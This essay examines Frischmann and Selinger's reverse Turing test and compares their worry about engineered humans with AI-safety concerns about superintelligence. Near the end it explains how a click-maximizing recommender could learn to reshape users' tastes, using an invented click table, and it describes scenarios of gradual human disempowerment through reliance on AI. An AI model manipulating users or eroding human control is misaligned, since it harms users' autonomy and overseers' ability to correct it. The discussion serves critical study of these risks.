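# Frischmann and Selinger's reverse Turing test and the dispute over AI risk

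## What the book argues, and what it says about intelligent machines

A reverse Turing test checks whether an observer can tell people in some setting apart from simple machines. The law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger developed such tests for *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), a book about how smartphones, online contracts, fitness trackers and other everyday systems shape the people who use them. They worry that people may come to behave like devices that someone else has programmed, and they rank this concern above the better-known worry that machines may come to think as well as people, or better.

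The better-known worry is that people could lose control of a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Many AI-safety researchers share this worry and consider such a loss of control an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### From Turing's test to the human side of the line

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the vague question of whether machines can think with a game that experimenters could run. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes of questions.

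Frischmann and Selinger call the boundary in this game the Turing line. AI researchers have long treated it as a finish line for machines, but people can also approach it from the other side if their surroundings make them predictable enough. Frischmann and Selinger admit that the line's existence is an assumption, since some scientists and philosophers hold that humans are only machines made of meat. They also suggest that crossing the line may matter less than what the race toward it does to people.

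Frischmann first set out the idea alone in a September 2014 working paper, *Human-Focused Turing Tests*. He offered the tests as a way to judge nudges, which are small changes to the setting in which people choose that steer them without forbidding anything. Selinger had been writing for magazines and newspapers since 2012 on related questions, such as whether autocomplete makes its users predictable. In 2016 Frischmann published an article on the "freedom to be off", and he and Selinger published an essay, *Utopia?*, which became the source of the book's central thought experiment. They finished the manuscript in the fall of 2017, so all their examples predate the public release of chatbots built on large language models. They later adapted one of the closing chapters into *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020) for an open-access collection.

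### Techno-social engineering

Frischmann and Selinger use the term "techno-social engineering" for processes in which technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. They considered milder words, such as "influence", but chose "engineering" because engineers design tools toward an end, and because the word invites a comparison between designing an environment and designing the people who live in it. The practice is as old as tools, but they think its reach is new, because networked sensors and software now track people across settings and adjust to each of them.

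One of the two encountered such a program when his son, a first grader, came home delighted that the school had picked him to wear an activity watch. A letter from the district explained that a $1.5 million grant was paying for the program, that the watch would record the boy's activity for nine days, and that he should keep it on while sleeping and showering. The father wrote to the superintendent and called the program child surveillance, a phrase nobody had yet used for it. Very little changed, because officials seemed to think that fuller disclosure and a proper consent procedure would settle the matter. He was less concerned about privacy than about the possibility that the program might teach a generation of children to find round-the-clock monitoring normal, which no one had counted among its drawbacks.

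The claim that such programs teach this is a guess. Frischmann and Selinger discuss a similar case, Oral Roberts University, which made students wear Fitbit trackers for physical education. They suppose that these students will accept surveillance more readily elsewhere, but acknowledge that this hypothesis needs testing.

People also do this to themselves. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover, steered students through a park by sending electrical current into a muscle in their thighs. He hoped to free walkers from looking at maps on their phones, and found that most of his volunteers wanted to use the freedom to check their email. Frischmann and Selinger argue that someone who lets a device steer their walking to save attention has accepted that bodily effort is something to reduce, and that the same reasoning applies to chewing or smiling, and eventually to making decisions.

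They trace the principle to the factory. Frederick Taylor, who studied industrial work around the turn of the twentieth century, believed that managers knew too little about what their workers did, and he said that "in the future the system must be first." His observers timed each task with stopwatches. He offered some workers far more than the going wage to see how much they could produce, and he redesigned jobs around the results. The redesigned jobs required less judgment and skill.

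Frischmann and Selinger draw on Joseph Weizenbaum as well as Taylor. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, warned that powerful computers tempt people to treat every human problem as a calculation. Taylor's method always needed more data, and he guessed when the data ran out. Phones and sensors now fill the gaps, and the method can extend beyond paid work to driving, exercise or the care of children. Frischmann and Selinger's main example of consumers managed in this way is the online contract that people accept with one click. Designers who each remove a little friction can together produce this kind of management, even if no manager intends it.

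This is the most useful part of the book's diagnosis because it identifies a pressure that exists even if no one wishes people harm. People are slow and expensive to keep, so a system built to minimize cost will work against much of what they ordinarily do, including learning by trial and error.

### Experience Machine n.0

Frischmann and Selinger rework a thought experiment from the 1970s to show where the pressure could lead. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could simulate any experience a person wanted, and asked whether anyone should plug in. He was arguing against hedonism, the view that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it feels good. Most people say they would decline, which suggests that they care about something besides how their lives feel.

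Experience Machine n.0 is a planet-wide web of sensors, data and automatic control that supplies everyone with the most happiness at the least social cost. Frischmann and Selinger intend it as a metaphor for the combined direction of several real technologies, not a prediction that anyone will build Nozick's device. Nozick's subject decides once, knowingly and for himself, whether to enter the machine, and the ordinary world carries on outside. People slide into Experience Machine n.0 over decades and have no outside world to return to. The question therefore becomes whether to build such a world for everybody, including people not yet born.

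In their 2020 chapter, Frischmann and Selinger add that the machine would shape people's desires as well as meet them. People adapt their expectations to their circumstances, so the most efficient way to satisfy billions of them is to make them want little. The machine might instead cultivate contented sages, if refined pleasures justified the extra resources, but it would still have decided what they cared about.

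Frischmann and Selinger expect most people to refuse to build the machine, but when they put the case to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, he answered that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be a greater value than democracy. They reply that building it amounts to forcing everyone to plug into Nozick's experience machine, and that people who disagree about the good life need a world with room for more than one answer.

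Frischmann and Selinger explain the refusals by the value people place on free will. A rival explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has, and one of their own variations gives it some support. In that variation, someone learns that she is already in a machine and may leave for an identical life outside. Frischmann and Selinger think most people would stay, as we would expect if status quo bias were at work. They answer that such people do not really believe the premise and are betting that the life they have is already free. They may be right, but then the thought experiment cannot show on its own that people value freedom over familiarity.

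How could anyone build such a world without deciding to? The book gives four routes, and they can run together:

- Small steps can lead down a slippery slope to a tipping point.
- Engineered complacency can speed the descent, by training people out of questioning new technology.
- Trillions of choices can add up, each of them rational when taken alone.
- Governments and firms can deploy "smart" systems for managing resources, with maximum happiness at minimum cost as the stated goal.

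Slippery-slope arguments have a poor reputation. The economist Richard Thaler has dismissed their use against nudges as a phobia, and he would judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a good slippery-slope argument names a plausible mechanism for each step and explains why the mechanism deserves attention. In their example, drivers who had grown used to navigation devices tracking their location found it easier to accept apps that shared it with friends. This supplies a mechanism for one step but does not show that the remaining steps will follow, and they grant that their forecast remains speculative.

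Frischmann and Selinger give the fullest treatment to the route through rational choices. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each gains the whole benefit of an extra sheep and bears only a fraction of the damage, so each adds sheep until the pasture fails. Frischmann and Selinger see the same structure in the adoption of technology and call it humanity's techno-social dilemma. A parent who accepts the activity watch, or a school that accepts free software, makes a defensible choice, but the harm is to habits and capacities that nobody is tracking. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. They liken users of technology to the sheep as well as the herders, and while Hardin's herders know that they are adding sheep, users often cannot tell whether they are choosing a change or having it imposed on them.

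### Engineered determinism and the two freedoms

Engineered determinism, the condition at the bottom of the slope, is a built environment that fixes people's beliefs, preferences and conduct to the point that they no longer decide these for themselves. Frischmann and Selinger treat the old question of whether physics already determines everything as a separate one, and answer it with a wager that people should live and organize society as if free will exists and matters. They define free will as a practical capability, which a person can have more or less of, to reflect on her beliefs, preferences, values and intentions and to settle them for herself.

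People in such a world would still be biologically human, and Frischmann and Selinger insist in the 2020 chapter that they would still deserve respect. But they would have lost humanity in another sense, the set of ideals and capacities that each generation inherits and owes to the next, and most of the people affected would have had no say in the loss.

Frischmann and Selinger defend two freedoms. The freedom to be off is freedom from programming, conditioning and control by others. Freedom from engineered determinism is free will and the practical ability to act on it. Each freedom depends on the other, since an off switch is little use to someone whose surroundings have trained her never to want it.

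Some of the book's proposals are modest. Frischmann and Selinger would keep household devices unconnected by default and only as smart as their task requires, with exceptions for good reason, such as a basement water sensor that has to alert someone. They want rules for automated roads like the internet's network-neutrality rules, so that a traffic system could not send a parent home from a child's soccer game to clear the way for a business meeting. They object to who sets the priorities for such systems, but not to artificial intelligence in general. They welcome self-driving cars, for example, which could save many lives.

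### What the authors say about intelligent machines

The publisher's description of the book opens with daily warnings about AI "rebelling against us" and contrasts them with a more immediate dilemma that few people notice. Frischmann and Selinger sum up their interest as "the engineering of unintelligent humans", not of intelligent machines. Frischmann repeated the point in an interview with UnHerd, a British online magazine, saying "In the end, it's not about intelligent machines taking over" and that he did not really care about the engineering of artificial intelligence.

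On a close reading, the motto and the interview show that Frischmann and Selinger chose to study one danger, which does not mean they deny another. The book goes further in one place, where they explain how people might come to rely on machines to govern their behavior. They do not expect this to happen because "sentient, autonomous AIs" enslave humanity. They call their own account simpler and "more plausible than the Frankensteinian alternatives", and they imagine its main elements falling into place within a few decades. They support this claim about likelihood by describing their own scenario, without examining the rival one.

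Two other passages come close to the subject without addressing it. One concerns Ray Kurzweil, the futurist and Google engineering director, who predicted that human brains would connect directly to the cloud by 2030 and that people would be able to back them up soon after. Frischmann and Selinger mention him while discussing people who would gladly shed their bodies. They reply that the logic that makes the body a nuisance will make thinking a nuisance too, but they do not discuss whether machines will surpass human minds.

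The other passage concerns Elon Musk, who has argued that people must merge with computers to avoid becoming "house cats" to artificial intelligence. Frischmann and Selinger explicitly raise the worry about superintelligence here but don't dispute it. They question the remedy, asking who will be doing the thinking if a company puts a device in someone's brain, and what the company will want in return. The passage gives readers who fear superintelligence no reason to fear it less, but it does give them a new reason to distrust one proposed defense.

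Frischmann and Selinger rank the dangers but don't argue at length against the one they rank lower. The book's index has no entry for superintelligence, existential risk or Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the worry. The text does use the phrase "existential threat", but to describe climate change.

### The argument for putting one danger first

Put in order, the scattered remarks suggest an argument of this shape:

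1. The reduction of people to something like simple machines is nearer than a takeover by intelligent machines.
2. It is already under way.
3. Most people overlook it, while warnings about intelligent machines draw wide attention.
4. A danger that is nearer, already under way and overlooked is more pressing than one that is not.
5. The engineering of people is therefore more pressing than the danger from intelligent machines.

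The second premise has the most support, at least if "under way" means that institutions and companies now shape habits on a large scale. The third needs qualifying. Nicholas Carr observes in the foreword that people have worried that machines might sap their humanity for as long as there have been machines. Frischmann and Selinger also say that critics often call new technology dehumanizing, and that the public dismisses this as alarmism. They can fairly claim that the charge goes untested, which their tests are meant to change. The fourth premise leaves out how bad and how likely each danger would be, and AI-safety writers have most to say in reply on those points.

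The first premise seems to conflict with Frischmann and Selinger's own words. Early in the book they describe the extreme outcome, in which people must accept whatever algorithms decide and behave like simple machines, and they write that such a future, should it arrive, "will be a long way off". Yet in the later passage about Frankensteinian alternatives, they refer to the next few decades. Both statements can be true, because companies might connect the smart environments within decades, while the full effect on the people inside might take much longer. By 2020 Frischmann and Selinger had gone further, writing that people are not fully predictable and programmable machines and that "in all likelihood, we never will be."

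If the worst outcome will probably never arrive, as Frischmann and Selinger believe, it cannot be urgent because it is near. Their fallback is that much of what matters about being human can disappear through partial losses along the way. This is a reasonable position, and it holds even if the worst never happens. But the losses that are near are partial ones, such as a weakened sense of direction or a habit of agreeing without reading. Frischmann and Selinger consider the outcome that might be as grave as human extinction to be remote. Treating the danger as both that near and that grave would overstate it.

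A later version of the objection avoids some of this difficulty by claiming less. In a 2023 essay titled *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits doubted that AI would destroy the world and used "existential" in its philosophical sense. He argued that people who hand their judgments to algorithms gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves, and also lose chance encounters and practice in critical thinking. He granted that the species would survive, but with an impoverished way of living. That could happen without a planet-wide machine or a fully programmed population.

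## How the reverse Turing test works, and objections to it

The reverse Turing test has two steps and examines one setting at a time, such as a workplace or a website. In step one, an observer compares the people in the setting with simple machines, which are programmed, fully predictable, and do not try to deceive. If the observer cannot tell them apart, a metaphorical yellow light comes on, which is a reason to slow down and look closer. In step two, people judge whether the setting has damaged anything of value, and the light turns red or green. Step one can be a real experiment, but in the book it is nearly always a thought experiment.

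The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected that when a machine passes Turing's original test, researchers still have to work out whether the machine is intelligent or the judge asked the wrong questions. Frischmann and Selinger think this further inquiry is the best thing about Turing's test, so they made it a separate step in their own two-step test.

### The observer, the machines and the room

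Judges in ordinary Turing tests already mistake some people for machines. At the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots, judges three times classified Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, as a computer. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. That mistake came from the judge's expectations of people, so it isn't evidence about whether Clay was thinking.

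Frischmann and Selinger therefore change the rules. In Turing's game the machine tries to pass for a person, but in their test nobody pretends, because pretence would spoil the comparison. A person could pass for a machine by simply saying nothing, as a car does, and a machine built to imitate people might produce a match through its own skill. The programmers of the simple machines agree not to confuse or outsmart the observer, and the people answer naturally. In one version, the experimenters falsely tell the people that the aim is to see whether the machines can fool anyone. The observer can be a person, or a computer that puts a fixed set of questions to everyone.

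Turing's judge could not see or hear the players, and Frischmann and Selinger conclude that a machine's success in the test depended largely on this restriction. A machine that passes for human over a keyboard would fail if the judge could see it. In *Reverse Turing Tests* (2016), an analysis of Frischmann's original paper, the philosopher John Danaher infers that a setting can also make it easier for people to look like machines. In the reverse test, the experimenter wants to measure this effect.

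Some support for the idea comes from a phone call to American Express that a *New York Times* writer described in 2014. During the call, he became convinced that he was talking to a computer. He called again and asked, and the speaker turned out to be a person in India. One explanation was that English was the speaker's second language. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that the job also contributed, since call centers script so much of what their workers may say.

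### Four tests

To test arithmetic, the observer sends everyone increasingly difficult sums. Unlike simple machines, people tire and make mistakes. Someone who kept pace with the machines for ten minutes would have a rare and probably useful talent, and Frischmann and Selinger see no reason to call her less human for it.

In the random-number test, the observer asks for a new number every five seconds for ten minutes and tries to predict the next one. A simple machine runs a starting number through a formula, so an observer who knows both can predict every answer. People instead follow habits, such as avoiding a number they have just used or returning to a favorite. A person mistaken for a machine on this test would have an odd skill of no obvious value, and again the result would show nothing about her humanity.

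Frischmann and Selinger include these two tests mainly to show that looking like a machine is not bad in itself. They think rationality and common sense matter more because both bear on what it means to be human.

Frischmann and Selinger define rationality as choosing whatever best serves one's goals with the means available. The observer might use problems like those of the economist Maurice Allais, who devised pairs of gambles in which many people choose inconsistently. A simple machine would choose consistently every time. People sometimes don't because of biases, such as excessive optimism, but they also have reasons that aren't failings. They notice details of context that the problem leaves out, act on ethical or symbolic grounds, and have preferences about which preferences to have. Frischmann and Selinger imagine an observer program that learns which questions best expose this irrationality,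 until it becomes a "perfect rationality detector". If even this detector mistook people for machines, the most likely explanation would be the setting. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has observed that behavior fits the rational model best under tight constraints, as among firms in competitive markets or people in subsistence farming.

Frischmann and Selinger borrow their definition of common sense from the philosopher Gerald Erion, who defines it as the knowledge and skills, including language, that practically every adult uses to get through the day. The observer would watch people for a long time in varied circumstances. Frischmann and Selinger expect the observer to mistake almost nobody for a machine, since even the least sophisticated adult has common sense by Erion's definition. They use this test mostly to ask how a population could lose its common sense.

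### Clicking "I agree"

Their best-developed example is the online contract. A user who wants an app must click a button to accept terms that are behind a link. The terms are long, she would struggle to understand them, and she cannot negotiate them. Reading them would take time and change nothing, so it is rational for her to click.

Clicking to agree is also predictable, since designers have left users little else to do. Users respond in the same way whether they are agreeing to terms for a website or for a television with a microphone in the living room, though the consequences may be very different. The parallel between contract pages and Taylor's factories is partly a guess, because Frischmann and Selinger found few published studies of how firms design these pages and relied partly on conversations with designers and lawyers.

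To run the test, an experimenter could program a simple machine to press the button whenever it appears. An observer who saw only the record of clicks could not tell the machine from the users. Frischmann and Selinger admit that they "have yet to run this experiment formally", though they are confident of the result.

Many people object that they do think about contracts, or once did. They say they decided at some point to click without reading and to trust journalists, courts and other users to catch anything outrageous. Frischmann and Selinger say they first reacted the same way, but they reply that people cannot say when they made this decision and are poor judges of what causes their own behavior. This is a fair reason to doubt users' memories of having deliberated, but a record of their clicks cannot prove that they never did.

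Frischmann and Selinger have a better answer to the objection that people never read mortgages or insurance policies either. A borrower who skips the fine print still thinks about the price. Online, the price often appears to be zero because the user gives up data and legal rights instead of money, so nothing prompts her to weigh anything. On this account the difference lies in the setting, which an experimenter could check by showing users what they give up.

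In *Humanity's Halting Problem*, a review of the book, Adam Riggio (2018) praises its account of how clicking works but thinks it misses why anyone treats an unread contract as binding. Agreement used to matter because the parties knew what they were agreeing to, but it is now legally binding even without that knowledge. His point bears on step two, because people also close pop-up windows by reflex and nobody worries about their humanity. Clicking "I agree" is troubling largely because it commits the person to something, which the comparison with a machine does not capture.

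### Inside the setting and afterwards

Frischmann and Selinger then ask how long the resemblance lasts. Suppose a government redesigns workplaces to nudge employees toward rational choices, and the rationality detector can no longer tell the employees from machines. Productivity and safety improve, and nobody is forced to do anything. Now suppose the detector still cannot tell them apart after they have gone home. In this second case, people become indistinguishable from machines and stay that way, whereas in the first the resemblance is confined to the workplace.

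Frischmann and Selinger do not condemn the lasting effect, since people who made more rational decisions all their lives might be better off. They expect its moral evaluation to be difficult and contested. They also leave open whether the habit of clicking through online contracts carries over into the rest of people's lives.

The distinction affects how a researcher should run the test, though they do not develop this point. To detect a lasting change, a researcher would have to test the same people before, during and after their time in the setting, and compare them with similar people who were never in it. A single match inside the setting could mean only that the setting left them no room to do anything else. In *Reversing Turing*, a 2020 article he wrote with Selinger, Frischmann describes changing his birthday on Facebook to a random summer date because he was tired of automated birthday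 notifications. When that date came, his inbox filled with greetings, including two from close relatives who knew his real birthday. The prompt seems to have overridden what they knew, but only while they were responding to it, and the anecdote doesn't show how they would have behaved without one.

### Alice and the loss of common sense

The case for a lasting loss rests on an argument about common sense. Alice gives a taxi driver an address and falls asleep. The driver wakes her and leaves, and she realizes she is in the wrong place. With common sense, she would look around, read the street signs, judge whether she is safe, and perhaps ask for directions. But suppose she cannot do this, because she has always relied on machines to navigate and has never had to think about being lost.

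In practice she would take out her phone. When one of the two put her problem to people on Facebook and Twitter, many told her to order an Uber, and several comments went by before someone expressed surprise that nobody had suggested asking a person for help. Frischmann and Selinger do not say that Alice lacks common sense if she uses her phone, since common sense may well tell her to carry one. What concerns them is the shift in what she relies on, from her own experience and the people around her to a technological system. They set out the possible consequence in seven steps, which in short are:

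1. People face common problems in everyday life.
2. They develop common-sense solutions, which depend on shared knowledge, language and social contact.
3. They also develop technology to solve problems, and this need not depend on knowledge that everyone shares.
4. Some technology solves everyday problems.
5. Where technology solves such a problem more efficiently, people are less likely to develop a common-sense solution.
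6. If technology solves all everyday problems, people will lack common sense, or at least the part of it that concerns solving problems.
7. People without common sense are indistinguishable from machines in at least one important respect.

Frischmann and Selinger concede that a step is missing between the fifth and sixth steps, one that explains how many small substitutions add up to a general loss. A person may forget how to read a map and still know what to do in a power cut. The sixth step also assumes that technology solves *every* everyday problem, which they admit may seem far-fetched.

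Riggio argues against Frischmann and Selinger's picture of a slippery slope, but he supplies part of the explanation it lacks. He thinks technology companies make money by finding the least tiring way to do each daily task and steering people toward it. This would explain why substitutions keep coming from many directions and who benefits from them, but it would not show that common sense runs out.

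A reviewer whom Frischmann and Selinger quote gives a reason to think technology might not reduce the need for common sense. Her mother never drove on highways, but she uses satellite navigation to take long trips and run errands in unfamiliar places, where she meets new problems. Technology had removed one demand on her common sense and created others. Frischmann and Selinger accept that this could happen, and describe it as moving parallel to the Turing line. One of their students, Clement Lee, suggested a more worrying version of the argument. He thought the greatest change would come when people lost common sense as a backup for when everything else had failed. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that technology solves every problem, only that people no longer know what to do when the technology stops working.

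### Objections to the method

Frischmann and Selinger sometimes claim too much for a match between people and machines. When they introduce the simple machine, they write that a match lets us infer that "something meaningful has been lost because of the engineered environment". Four pages later, however, the person who matches the machines at arithmetic has lost nothing. Their two-step procedure resolves the conflict, since a match only starts the inquiry and step two decides whether there was a loss. But the judgment then depends mostly on step two, and they give no procedure for it as definite as the one for step one. They also assume that the environment produced the behavior, which a match alone cannot show, because the talented calculator may have been just as good at arithmetic before she entered that environment.

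The test can miss losses as well. In their introduction, Frischmann and Selinger describe people who cannot stop checking their phones as caught in addiction by design. Such a person acts against her own goals, so a test for perfect rationality would immediately identify her as human. But they say that their list of tests is incomplete, and they later propose others for free will.

"Machine-like" also means too rational in one test and lacking common sense in another. In their book, Frischmann and Selinger call clicking "I agree" perfectly rational, while in *Reversing Turing* they say it arguably lacks common sense. Quartz's interview with Frischmann, *Instead of asking, "are robots becoming more human?" we need to ask*, lists common sense, rational thinking and irrational thinking as all intrinsically human. The two meanings are compatible, because a pocket calculator is perfectly consistent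 and has no knowledge of ordinary life. Because they differ, though, no single scale runs from human to machine, and a new technology could make people more machine-like on one test and less so on another.

Danaher points out that the traits on such a scale will reflect cultural assumptions. He gives the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger, who argued while filming *The Terminator* that a machine would say "I will be back" rather than "I'll be back." The director disagreed, but both men were relying on their own ideas of how a machine would speak.

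Ignas Kalpokas, who reviewed the book for LSE, takes Frischmann and Selinger to be defending the mystery and unpredictability central to being human. If so, they are defending the wrong thing, because a person who always keeps her promises is predictable and nobody thinks her less human for it. They seem to know this, since they say that everyone follows scripts when exchanging pleasantries and that doing so can be sensible. They argue that online contracts are different because their design makes it irrational to depart from the script. This is a good reply, and it improves the test by shifting attention from how regular people's behavior is to how much choice the setting leaves them. It also makes a match less informative, since an experimenter can make almost anyone match a simple machine by offering her only one button.

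An observer who sees only behavior can also mistake human weakness for machine-like rationality. Danaher mentions employers who enroll workers in retirement plans automatically and let them opt out. The workers who stay in look like rational planners, but many stay in because of inertia. Frischmann and Selinger come close to conceding the point when they imagine a traveler who lets a device steer her body. She may look like a machine while thinking hard about something else, and they say that a suitable test is probably impossible without at least inferring what is going on in her mind.

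The historian Lara Freidenfelds, a friend of Frischmann's, agrees with the book's broad concern but objects to how he and Selinger apply the test. In Nursing Clio's *Are Our Smart Devices Turning Us into Dumb Humans?*, she discusses their warning that smart kitchens might discourage people from learning to cook. She notes that women did the cooking for centuries, and few people worried about what men were failing to develop by not cooking. She argues that testing one innovation at a time treats existing arrangements as the standard, though these suit some people better than others. A single mother with two jobs may find more humanity in a microwave dinner with her children than in leaving them in front of the television while she cooks. Freidenfelds would apply the test to all of a person's daily activities, old and new, and to the alternatives she realistically has.

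A discussion below the Nursing Clio review extends the point to disability. Glasses that whisper the names of acquaintances might dehumanize someone who can't be bothered to remember them but greatly help someone with face blindness. Step two allows for all of this, because Frischmann and Selinger want evaluation to depend on context. But in their own examples, they mostly start from a new device and ask what it takes away.

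A more radical criticism concerns the line between human and machine itself. In *The Perfect User*, published in Real Life, Cherie Lacey, Catherine Caudwell and Alex Beattie argue that people have long used the category of the "human" to exclude women, people of color and disabled people, and that efforts to protect humanity from technology may revive those hierarchies. They are criticizing the "humane technology" movement led by the former Google designer Tristan Harris and do not mention Frischmann and Selinger, so their criticism applies to the book only by extension. Kalpokas, who does discuss the book, is milder. He finds its call for a "new humanism" underdeveloped and suggests that posthumanist thinkers, who question the traditional picture of the human being, might offer a better way forward.

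Frischmann and Selinger try to avoid the problem by looking for changes in particular capacities and leaving others to define what is essential to humanity. This works well enough for arithmetic, but less well for the common-sense test. They mention that Alice might fail to get her bearings because of a physical or cognitive disability. An observer who mistook her for a machine for that reason would have learned nothing about the setting. The remedy is to compare each person with herself in different settings, and never with a standard human being.

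Artificial intelligence has meanwhile undone much of the old contrast between people and machines. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a computer system at the same time and then pick the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it 73 percent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the exercise in Finnish, where the language and culture were expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

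Even the random-number test has become less reliable, because some language models share the human habits it uses to identify people. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of the language model Llama 3.1 for random numbers from 0 to 10. The "aligned" versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, strongly favored 7. When they produced ten numbers in a row, they usually avoided repeats, though truly random sequences of that length typically contain some.

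Common sense is not a fixed human standard either. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) collected judgments from 2,046 people and 35 models and measured how far each agreed with the majority. Agreement varied significantly among both the people and the models.

None of this refutes the reverse Turing test, because Frischmann and Selinger stipulated a simple machine as the baseline, and a modern chatbot is not one. The stipulation protects the test from progress in AI, but the drawback is that being mistaken for a machine, in their sense, means behaving in some setting as a short script would, and no longer like the machines people talk to every day.

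## How AI-safety writers can answer

No AI-safety writer appears to have answered *Re-Engineering Humanity* by name. But writers in the field have given good replies to other arguments that the engineering of people is a greater danger than intelligent machines.

### Whether the two dangers compete

The simplest reply is that both dangers can be real. One company may be making its customers predictable while another builds a machine it will fail to control, and the first is no reason to doubt the second. Anyone who wants to put one danger first also has to show either that the two compete for limited attention or that one is much larger.

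People often assume in public debate that work on social harms competes with work on existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to warn about existential risk, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites the remark as an example of how the two kinds of harm are commonly separated without exploring the links between them. She argues that smaller social harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, in which case work on those harms may also be work on existential risk.

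Even if the two dangers are compatible, they can compete for people's time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine how people might lose control of society in small steps, and they think this risk calls for substantially different research and policies from a sudden takeover by AI. A researcher who tests whether a language model deceives its operators is not working on one-click contracts. Frischmann and Selinger could therefore argue that work on one danger takes attention from the other, but they would also have to show that extra work on theirs would do more good.

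### What can be undone

AI-safety writers can also reply that extinction is irreversible, whereas people can relearn a habit and legislatures can rewrite contract law. Irreversibility is central to the usual definitions of existential risk, two of which Kasirzadeh cites. Nick Bostrom's, from 2013, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), similarly includes extinction and any decline in humanity's potential from which it cannot recover. By either definition, a terrible century followed by a recovery is not an existential catastrophe, and neither is a school program that accustoms children to activity watches, unless it leads to something far worse.

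However, the worst case Frischmann and Selinger describe could meet both definitions. If Experience Machine n.0 were permanent, people would lose the ability to choose any other future, even though the species survived in comfort. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, explicitly count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. A hedonist might deny that the machine is a dystopia, and Bostrom's word "desirable" allows that view. But anyone unsure what a good future looks like has a reason to count permanently losing the choice as a loss of potential.

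The slow pace of the change causes a further difficulty, because Ord takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, and a slide over several decades may not contain one. Kasirzadeh rejects this restriction, and Bostrom had already allowed for slow disasters. In a 2002 paper that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he described a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. He added that early choices may determine whether humanity ends up on such a track. Counting slow disasters as catastrophes seems right, since an irreversible loss is just as serious if it takes fifty years.

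The appeal to stakes is therefore strong against near-term, partial losses and weak against a permanent Experience Machine n.0. In between, its strength depends on how easily people could recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a reason for pessimism about recovery. Each decision to rely on AI makes acting without it slightly harder, until a society may have dismantled the skills and institutions it would need to manage alone. Recovery would still be possible in principle, unlike after extinction, but the reply that "habits can change" would no longer be very reassuring.

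### Predictable users and the reward for clicks

Safety writers can also reply that they already count the loss of human agency as a risk of AI. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of such risks, has a category for it. The category's description mentions people who delegate key decisions to AI systems and become "cognitively enfeebled".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Frischmann and Selinger thank in their acknowledgments among many others, comes closest to the book's concern. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Designers typically set these algorithms to maximize clicks. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they like, but Russell argues that it can do so more effectively by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thinks that people with more extreme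 political views are more predictable, so an algorithm could get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

An invented example shows how changing a user's tastes could get a system more clicks. A user with broad tastes clicks on 30 percent of what the system recommends. The system could use its first 200 recommendations for material that she clicks on only 20 percent of the time, but that gradually narrows her interests to one subject. After that, she clicks on half of what it recommends.

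| Plan | Clicks from the first 200 recommendations | Clicks from the next 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present tastes | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Narrow her tastes first | 40 | 400 | 440 |

The second plan gets fewer clicks at first but catches up after 300 recommendations. A system that learns by trial and error to maximize total clicks could settle on this plan even if nobody had programmed it to manipulate people and it had no representation of what a person is. The user would have moved toward the Turing line because her predictability added 140 clicks to the total.

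The example shows an incentive that real systems may be unable to act on. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that existing ones do. People are hard to change, and a system may gain far more by catering to the tastes they already have. In the invented example, if narrowing the user's interests raised her later click rate only to 31 percent, the second plan would get 288 clicks, fewer than the first. A commenter on the post adds that extreme political content also attracts clicks immediately, so a system might recommend it even if it changed nobody. Russell acknowledges part of the problem in the World Economic Forum's video interview *What is AI?* (2022), where he says that his claim rests on mathematical models and that the companies do not share the data that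 could settle the matter.

### Enfeeblement and slow catastrophes

Russell also worries about enfeeblement, the loss of human skill and self-direction through reliance on machines. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says a future in which most people have little autonomy or knowledge would be a disaster, and mentions it alongside nuclear war and the destruction of the biosphere. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to. He thinks that if machines remove the need to learn, the culture that rewards learning could decay very quickly. His example of the result is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and attend remote lectures.

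Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a society might lose control to AI without a coup. As AI makes problems faster and more complicated, the only practical way to cope is to use more AI. People hand over nearly all intellectual work, and eventually physical work, and have little reason to acquire skills. In the end they no longer understand how their civilization runs and could not take back control of it. The mechanism resembles humanity's techno-social dilemma, since each step is convenient and nobody chooses the result.

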